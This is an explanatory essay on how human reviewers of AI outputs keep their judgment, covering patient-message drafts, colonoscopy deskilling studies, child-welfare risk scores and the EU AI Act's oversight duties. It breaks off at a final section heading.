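# Who oversees the human reviewers of AI systems, and how their judgment is kept sharp

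## Reviewers of AI outputs and the people who check their work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening in it, and measures its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. In the simplest form of oversight, a person called a reviewer looks at the system's outputs and accepts, changes or rejects each one. Many studies examine whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, but researchers know much less about how reviewers keep their expertise through years of reading machine output, a question the paper lists as open. Second-level oversight is any arrangement that checks, trains or supports reviewers, as distinct from checking the AI itself.

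A physician answering patient messages is an ordinary example of a reviewer. In pilot schemes at several clinics, a language model inside the electronic health record drafts a reply and the physician decides what to send. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes an exchange with a patient whose knee had improved and whose elbow hurt. The 103-word draft mentioned a possible X-ray or a referral for physical therapy. The physician sent a 59-word reply instead. The draft already ended with a line saying that a person had reviewed and edited it.

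That physician was plainly paying attention, and others seem to be too. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, and in the real-world pilots among them, clinicians nearly always had to edit before sending. But suppose that after three years the same physician changes very few drafts. The drafts may have improved, or the physician may have stopped reading them in full. Researchers commonly measure how much clinicians change the drafts, but that figure would fall in either case. The patient never sees the draft, colleagues have their own inboxes, and a manager may see little beyond how quickly replies go out. The physician is also poorly placed to notice, because missing an error feels the same as reading a draft that has none.

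### Lost skill, deference and capture

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system through practice, but the AI now does the work that gave them that practice. Gaube and colleagues add that reviewers often never learn how their cases turned out, and they cite evidence of skill loss among endoscopists. Sterz and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that developers build many of these systems to outperform human experts, and the same experts then become the overseers.

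Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss what it fails to flag. Here the physician could still write a good reply from scratch but no longer thinks to question the draft on the screen. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that this tendency is strongest under time pressure and heavy workload. Clinics tend to introduce drafting tools to relieve those conditions, and a careful review uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

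A reviewer is captured when their judgment comes to serve the interest of the party whose work is under review, or of an employer who wants quick approvals. A captured reviewer can see the fault but lets it pass. This can happen without any dishonesty. If an objection takes ten minutes and an approval takes one click, and the clinic counts replies per hour, the physician's idea of what is worth objecting to will probably shift. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs, and Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites both harmful incentives and lack of competence as reasons overseers are unreliable.

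In principle, testing can tell the three apart. A test of unaided performance (how well a person does the task without the AI) identifies lost skill, because the deskilled reviewer does badly and the other two do well. When the AI is on and the verdict has no consequences for the reviewer, the one who defers to the machine still misses its errors, while the captured one finds them. In a real clinic, the failures are harder to tell apart because they reinforce one another. A quota discourages close reading, and a physician who seldom reads closely gets less practice.

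### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists can measure part of a reviewer's judgment. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the reviewer's job as signal detection, a theory of how people tell a signal from noise. The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Impressions of good outputs cluster around a low value and impressions of bad outputs around a higher one, and the two clusters overlap. In the textbook model, both are bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written d', measures how well the reviewer tells bad outputs from good, and is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The threshold is the level of wrongness above which the reviewer objects.

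Two observable rates are enough to calculate d'. One is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer catches, the other the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags. The formula is

d' = z(share of bad outputs caught) − z(share of good outputs flagged)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve. Take a reviewer who catches 80 percent of bad outputs and wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones. The z-value of 80 percent is 0.84 and that of 10 percent is −1.28, so d' = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12.

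Suppose the employer presses for approvals until the reviewer flags only 2 percent of good outputs. The reviewer's skill has not changed, so d' is still 2.12. The z-value of 2 percent is −2.05, so the z-value for bad outputs is 2.12 − 2.05 = 0.07, which corresponds to a catch rate of about 53 percent. Another reviewer is under no pressure and still flags 10 percent of good outputs, but has lost skill, so d' has dropped to 1.35. This reviewer also catches about 53 percent of bad outputs, because 1.35 − 1.28 = 0.07.

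The table applies these rates to 1,000 outputs of which 50 are bad, an invented but not outlandish proportion.

| Reviewer | d' | Bad outputs caught (of 50) | Good outputs flagged (of 950) | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.12 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Under pressure to approve | 2.12 | 26 | 19 | 58% |
| After losing skill | 1.35 | 26 | 95 | 22% |

The last column should worry anyone who manages reviewers, because an organisation usually investigates the outputs a reviewer objects to and forgets the ones the reviewer approves. Judged on objections alone, the reviewer under pressure looks like the best of the three, with nearly twice the original success rate, but the number of bad outputs approved has risen from 10 to 24. One way to detect these misses is to use planted cases, which are items with a known right answer that the tester puts into ordinary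 work.

The remedies also differ. Training is of little use to the reviewer under pressure. To catch 80 percent of bad outputs again while flagging only 2 percent of good ones, that reviewer would need a d' of about 2.9, well above their original level, whereas taking the pressure off restores the old result without training. If the reviewer who has lost skill is told to be stricter, the catch rate can return to 80 percent, but they will then flag about 30 percent of good outputs, which few organisations will tolerate for long. This reviewer needs practice, with feedback on which verdicts were right.

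The best threshold for flagging outputs depends on how common faults are and how much worse it is to miss a fault than to object needlessly. If one output in twenty is faulty, a threshold that flags 10 percent of good outputs is right for someone who considers a missed fault about twelve times as bad as a needless objection, while one that flags 2 percent is right if the ratio is only a little over two. Pressure to approve therefore leads reviewers, in effect, to weigh errors by their consequences for the clinic instead of the patient, which can fairly be called capture.

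Automation bias may affect both the threshold and d'. A reviewer who trusts the machine may want more proof before contradicting it, which raises the threshold. The same reviewer may also look less carefully and take in less evidence, which lowers d' in daily work even though the underlying ability is intact. Langer and colleagues give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect both quantities, so finding a change in either one is the first step in a diagnosis.

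Calibration has two senses. In the first, borrowed from measuring instruments, a calibrated reviewer's judgments agree with an independent standard. The standard has to be independent because two physicians in one clinic may agree about every draft and still have drifted together from the guideline they are both supposed to apply. The second sense concerns confidence. When a calibrated reviewer is 90 percent certain of their verdicts, about 90 percent of those verdicts should turn out right. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time but feels 95 percent sure has a decent record but is poorly calibrated, which is a problem in practice because such a person rarely asks for a second opinion.

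### Forms of second-level oversight

Other professions developed several ways to maintain their members' judgment long before AI. In clinical supervision, which psychotherapists and social workers rely on heavily, a practitioner regularly presents casework to a more senior one and receives feedback and guidance. Case consultation is narrower, with the practitioner discussing particular cases with an expert or group outside their line of management. In peer review, colleagues of similar standing examine a practitioner's finished work. In an audit, someone compares a sample of work or records with a written standard and reports the result to a manager, a regulator or the public. An auditor may also do a back-check, independently repeating a sample of the work to see whether the answer is the same.

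In supervision and consultation, practitioners often choose which cases to discuss, and they naturally bring the ones that felt difficult. A reviewer who approved a bad output without noticing anything wrong would have no reason to bring it up. Peer reviewers and auditors can find such approvals by drawing their own sample, but a finished record gives them little idea of what the reviewer was thinking, which a supervisor can ask about.

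Writers on social work usually divide supervision into three functions: administrative (workload, rules and accountability to the employer), educational (teaching knowledge and skill) and supportive (helping with the strain of the job). For a reviewer of AI outputs, teaching mostly affects d', while administrative targets and deadlines can move the threshold in either direction. Support presumably matters most to a reviewer who has to keep objecting when everyone around them wants them to approve. One supervisor often performs all three functions, which can be awkward because practitioners may hesitate to show their most doubtful decision to the person who writes their appraisal.

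Some evidence suggests that reviewers want this kind of company. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. When asked what would help, participants raised four main needs: exchange with other overseers, a clear understanding of the role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, and a meaningful part in the process. These small workshops on software design are evidence of what reviewers ask for, but they did not test whether talking to colleagues would help anyone catch more grading errors.

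Gaube and colleagues propose a scheme with at least three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns over weeks and may retrain the AI or reorganise the work, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. Their running example is software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist reviews what the software flags, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the AI. The senior radiologist comes closest to second-level oversight, but most of the scheme's detail concerns the flow of information about the AI. Gaube and colleagues discuss the upkeep of reviewers only briefly, saying that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it and that sustaining this expertise takes deliberate investment in training.

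### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, as consolidated in July 2026, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though on a generous reading a provider can meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual.

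Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 specifies how to establish that someone is competent or when to check again, and neither requires anyone to watch for decline. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources. They must monitor the AI system and keep its logs for at least six months. Those logs could help an auditor of reviewers, but neither article requires anyone to use them that way. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

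Researchers' lists of what an overseer needs go further than Article 26 of the Act. Faas and colleagues summarise the four requirements of Sterz and colleagues as the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct (a reviewer should not be exhausted or drunk) and fitting intentions, meaning the motivation to do the job properly. A medical commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, adds time to assess the outputs. Article 26 includes competence and authority, and its "support" might stretch to cover time, but it has no counterpart to intentions. A deployer who pays reviewers for each output they approve could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 26(2). In this respect, the Act does less about capture than about any other failure.

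None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending act usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also loosened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

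More detail may come from Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, which the amended Act provides for, and from technical standards for high-risk systems, which European standards bodies are drafting. The implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows one such standard published, on quality management, and the rest in development. The guidelines or the standards could lead to a rule on keeping reviewers competent, such as a requirement to show at intervals that they still have a minimum level of unaided skill. Such a rule would have to define what counts as passing, and Gaube and colleagues warn that criteria for effective oversight are hard to make testable.

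### Who checks the checkers

Adding a second level of review raises the question of who oversees it, and a third level raises the same question again. According to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), further review can help when a reviewer misses a failure through ordinary fallibility, but not when the reviewer lacks the understanding to recognise that kind of failure. If two people each miss 20 percent of faults independently, 4 percent get past both, but if they share a blind spot and miss the same faults, 20 percent still do. An extra person can even make things worse. Working through a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The question of who checks the checker stops recurring only when a check rests on something firmer than another opinion, such as a planted case whose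 answer the tester already knows, or a patient who returns with an elbow that still hurts and an X-ray that shows why.

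## Endoscopists before, during and after AI assistance

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back out. The main purpose is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Adenomas are easy to miss because one examination produces about 50,000 frames of video, and a polyp (any growth on the lining) may be recognisable in only a few of them. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy*, a review from November 2026, cites studies in which endoscopists missed about 26 percent of adenomas at the first examination.

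Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist reviews this AI output, deciding whether each box marks something worth removing. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, cite counts of 26 or 27 false alerts per examination, most of them momentary. The endoscopist also has to keep searching the rest of the screen, because the software misses some growths and can mark only what the camera shows.

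The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A laboratory examines the removed tissue, so the rate doesn't depend on the doctor's opinion. Nobody knows which patients had an adenoma that was missed, but a doctor who finds adenomas in 15 percent of patients when colleagues with similar patients find them in 35 percent is clearly missing many. According to the same review, rates within a single health system ranged from 7.4 to 52.5 percent, and each additional percentage point was associated with a 3 percent lower risk of a cancer appearing between examinations.

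The rate doesn't count a second adenoma in the same patient or distinguish tiny growths from large ones. It also leaves out harmless tissue that the doctor removed, so a higher rate may mean that the doctor is spotting adenomas better or only that they are removing more doubtful growths.

The detection rate usually rises when the software is on. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without. Those trials tested the doctor and the machine together. Two later studies of what happens to the doctor's own detection reached different conclusions.

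### Unaided detection in Poland

Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. It came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it. The study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

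Before the software was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 0.69 times what they had been. Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes a comment published with the paper that called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

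The fall in detection is fairly clear, but its cause is uncertain. On 1 January 2022, early in the second period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The records gave no reason for the examination for more than a third of all patients. Zhou considers such differences between the periods a major concern and thinks statistical adjustment probably did not remove them. She also finds it unclear how patients were selected. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to the earlier period, which looks more like a quota than a count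 of every eligible patient.

With the software on, the detection rate in the second period was only 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had managed alone a few months earlier. The software may have done little in these centres, or the doctors may have looked less carefully whether it was on or off. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall has nothing to do with AI. Budzyń and colleagues go further with the same numbers, suggesting that AI looks good in randomised trials partly because exposure to it has made the doctors in the comparison group worse. Zhou replies that one would need to know, for each trial, whether those doctors had used AI at all.

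The fall was also uneven across centres. Detection dropped from 39.7 to 27.6 percent at the centre with the highest initial rate, but only from 21.7 to 20.9 percent at the centre with the lowest. In UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. She may be right, but Budzyń and colleagues mention another possible explanation, regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period has usually had some luck as well as skill, so its next rate tends to be closer to the average even if nobody's ability has changed.

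### Before, during and after in Norway

The Norwegian trial, which shares an author with the Polish study, followed doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Six of the doctors were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's quality registry uses this share as a proxy for the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory result.

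| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. The inexperienced doctors found more with the software on, but their results did not differ significantly from baseline after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that exposure to the software had produced neither upskilling nor deskilling.

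When the analysis allows for differences between doctors, the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were 1.03 times their odds before it was introduced, which is practically no change. Their unadjusted rate rose from 31.9 percent before AI to 36.3 percent after its removal, so they appeared to keep more than half of their gain. Most of that difference came from a change in who performed the colonoscopies. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates performed 56 in the last phase, compared with 299 in the first, so they pulled the average down much less.

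Even that figure may hide a small loss. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes make polyps more likely. The doctors had also gained an average of 17 months of practice since the first phase, and people at this stage of a career normally improve. Without a comparison group that never used the software, we can't tell how good they would have become on their own.

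### How far the two studies disagree

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by the doctor |
| AI during the later unaided work | Still in use on other days | Removed |
| Length of study | 6 months | 3 years and 7 months |
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Their unaided colonoscopies, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
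| Odds of detection after, relative to before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two studies in the last row conflict less than the headlines suggest. Their intervals overlap, and the difference between their estimates could be due to chance (p is about 0.07). If the odds really fell to 0.8 times their old value, a drop of about 4 percentage points from a starting rate of 28 percent, neither study's result would be surprising.

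Pedersen and colleagues put their trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real change, at 87 percent for a rise from 30 to 35 percent. That figure is correct only for both groups of doctors combined. For the experienced group alone, the trial had nearly a 90 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a 3-point fall. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large lasting loss among these six doctors, but weak evidence against a modest one.

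The choice of outcome could also matter, because the Norwegian measure leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, and a slightly less attentive doctor will presumably miss the smallest growths first. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) per colonoscopy was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the doctors there may have been missing mostly small growths. That would make the fall in Poland less dangerous for patients than the main figure implies, although advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a real decline.

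Pedersen and colleagues emphasize the timing most. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. This is plausible, but only a study that measured the same doctors' unaided work both during the period of AI use and after it could confirm it.

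I find another difference at least as important, namely how far the doctors relied on the software in the first place.

The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI assistance than without it. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* describes a randomised trial in German private practices that likewise found no benefit for experienced gastroenterologists. Barkun and colleagues' interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists suggest a possible reason. Doctors early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, while most of those late in their careers found the alert boxes distracting and stopped using the software. Doctors who ignore the boxes don't rely on the software, so removing it has little effect on their performance.

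A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors for longer, tracking one Japanese centre for three years with the software in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched colonoscopies, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25 percent kept improving without AI, and the others stayed level. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that developers of the software were among the investigators. It also described the fall in detection in the Polish study as worst among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

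*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the boxes draw attention away from serious growths and toward trivial ones. But cancers are usually hard to overlook, so a gap that large may instead mean that sicker patients went to the rooms without AI. If so, the comparison between rooms is unreliable, though the trend over time within each kind of room may still hold.

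Reviews from the autumn of 2026 leave the question of deskilling open. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or a design open to confounding. Budzyń and two co-authors had already described their work as hypothesis-generating in a December 2025 reply to letters.

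### Lost skill or reduced effort

If AI did cause the Polish fall, the doctors may have become less able to recognise an adenoma, or they may have been just as able but looked less hard. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, although the word "deskilling" in their title suggests the first. They suppose that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

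The speed of the change also favours reduced effort over deskilling as the explanation. Budzyń and colleagues argue against ordinary drift over time because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument counts against deskilling, since these doctors would have had to lose, within about three months, a measurable part of an ability built up over decades, while still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI.

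The simplest measure of effort is withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the lining on the way out, but the Polish study had no data on it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both results could be explained by reduced attention, but neither shows how endoscopists' eyes move when the AI is off. Testing the doctors without AI on recorded examinations with known adenomas would show more directly whether the skill itself had declined.

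Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. There is little sign of such a benefit in the Polish data, because the detection rate with AI was no better than the doctors' unaided rate before AI was introduced. Their practical advice, which does not depend on the theory, is that hospitals should schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off and audit performance with and without AI separately.

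### How many colonoscopies it takes to notice

A separate audit of unaided work sounds easy, but for a single doctor the numbers are too small. The standard formula for the number of procedures needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, the terms in square brackets come to 0.203 + 0.174 = 0.377, and the squared difference is 0.0036. So n = 7.85 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820 colonoscopies in each period.

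In the three months before AI was introduced, the Polish doctors contributed an average of 42 colonoscopies each. At that pace, one doctor would need almost five years of procedures both before and after the change, and by then the patients and the equipment would have changed too. With 100 procedures in each period, roughly what the Norwegian trial asked of each doctor, a doctor whose ability had not changed would still have about a one in six chance of showing a fall of 6 percentage points or more. Pedersen and colleagues count three experienced doctors who got worse and three who got better, but even the largest changes, from 36.1 to 28.5 percent and from 14.3 to 27.7 percent, could be due to chance.

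If a hospital pools its doctors' results, twenty doctors working at the Polish pace would together reach 820 colonoscopies in about three months, enough to reveal a decline they all shared but not to identify who needed help. The hospital would also need to know how detection would have changed without AI. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) included such a comparison, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 facilities that received the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at 97 that did not. But the investigators had no record of which procedures used the AI, so they could not examine unaided work. An editorial on the study warns that the software might hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes the software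 away (summarised in Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). The VA has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities, so any later study of deskilling there will have no unexposed group.

More detailed measurements might reduce the number of procedures needed. A detection rate records only whether each colonoscopy found an adenoma, whereas a score for how thoroughly the doctor inspected the bowel could use the whole recording. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes software that rates the procedure from its video. If such scores predict missed adenomas, a hospital could compare a doctor's technique on days with and without AI after far fewer than 820 examinations.

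## Child-abuse hotline screeners who work with a risk score

At the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, workers called screeners use a risk score to help decide whether the county should investigate a family. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation. Screeners need a supervisor's approval to go against the highest scores, so oversight of the screener is part of the decision itself. An endoscopist, by contrast, decides alone whether a box on the screen marks a polyp.

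The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that the county introduced in August 2016. It estimates the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes what happens after someone, often a teacher, doctor or relative, reports a concern. State law requires an investigation if the allegation meets Pennsylvania's definition of abuse. In the other 85 percent or so of cases, mostly allegations of neglect, the screener decides whether the report should be investigated.

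The screener reads the allegation, looks up the family in the county's linked records, such as earlier child-protection cases and arrests, and runs the tool. The model uses these records, not the caller's account. It scores every child in the household from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score. If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, a "High Risk Protocol" notice replaces the number. The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision to close the report without a visit. Since November 2018, a low-risk notice has recommended closing some reports with low scores and no young children, but a screener can still investigate these without a supervisor's approval. For all other reports, the screener sees the number and there is no default.

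Screeners almost never learn how their cases turned out, except after a death or near-death, when they may hear that someone wrongly closed a report. Investigators work in other offices and never see the score.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

In the tool's first 17 months, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether screeners followed the score they were shown. The researchers recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with those screeners had seen. Their data, which also covered the 19 months before the launch, contained 11,802 reports on which a screener had a real choice.

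Screeners had clearly started to use the tool, since their choices followed the risk scores more closely after its introduction. Among children whose correct score warranted the high-risk flag, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. Screeners investigated about 45 percent of all reports both before and after the change, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can handle.

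But the screeners also used their own judgment. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the children whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of those whose score was correct or too high. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the children whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Since the investigators hadn't seen the scores, their decisions are fairly good evidence that the screeners had picked the right families.

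The screeners had more trouble with overstated scores. Below the top range, they investigated children with overstated scores about as often as children with correct scores. In the top range, they investigated 66 percent of all flagged children and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. The second figure is less worrying than it sounds because most of the errors in the scores were small. Many of the children flagged by mistake probably had correct scores just below the cut-off and may have needed a visit anyway.

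All of this could have happened without any screener noticing the fault. The correct records were still in the county's database, and a screener who read them would form an impression of the family that didn't depend on the score. The fault showed that screeners were making a second, partly independent assessment of the same family. That is valuable, but it differs from being able to look at a score and tell that it is wrong.

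### The racial gap with and without screeners

Another way to judge the screeners is to compare their decisions with the tool alone, meaning a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the model labels high-risk. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues made this comparison for Black and white children in 2022. The county then sent them better data, and the same team repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

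| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

In the first analysis, the gap was 20 points for the tool alone and 9 points for screeners using it, so the main result held in the new data. A different cut-off would not remove the difference, although the hypothetical policy does investigate more children than the screeners did (about 59 percent of the two groups together, against 47 percent). By the team's counts, investigating only the children flagged as mandatory would leave a gap of 11.7 points, and adding the medium-risk children to the high-risk ones would leave one of 13.9.

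Cheng's team concludes that workers reduced the disparity in the algorithm. But the first row of the table shows that the screeners' gap was about the same before the tool arrived, so they may just have kept judging families much as they had before.

A smaller gap also doesn't prove better judgment, since the two groups of children may face different risks. The corrected data reversed the result on accuracy. Before the correction, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the screeners for 46.5 percent; afterward, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and the screeners for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer believe their data can show which is more accurate. They add that accuracy here means correctly predicting the model's target outcomes, which is not quite what screeners are trying to do.

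Rittenhouse and colleagues find a larger effect of the tool on the screeners themselves. They count reports instead of children and cover 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract to the county and have an interest in a company that does such work.

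### Whether children were safer

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county, with 4,681 cases (*Better Together?*, 2025). Small teams of social workers, each led by at least one supervisor, met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could choose to consult a score from 1 to 20, but kept full discretion over the decision. Teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

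In the latest version of the paper, from February 2026, hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The January 2025 version put the reduction at 29 percent, so the exact size is somewhat uncertain. Teams with the score investigated more of the children who were actually coming to harm, though the overall share of families investigated did not change and teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

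Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that teams wrote during their discussions, and suggest that the score helped workers who did not follow it by saving them the effort of piecing together a family's history. This would have let them pay more attention to information the model did not have, such as a recent change in the household. The gains were largest in complicated cases, which fits this explanation, but the explanation is still an inference from the notes.

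Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, are less encouraging. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of team discussions of 207 reports. The teams had a risk score for some of these reports and were supposed to reach an initial view before opening it. Nobody in the transcripts questioned a score that matched the team's initial view, but workers usually explained away one that didn't, saying for example that the model gave too much weight to old history or lacked information about a recent divorce. A high score changed the final decision in only two cases.

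These workers were certainly independent of the tool, but it is unknown whether they were right, because the transcripts don't record what later happened to the children. Some of their objections were sound, since the model lacked the current allegation. Still, a team that accepts a score only when it matches its members' judgment will rarely learn from it and is not checking it very well.

### Green's case against oversight policies

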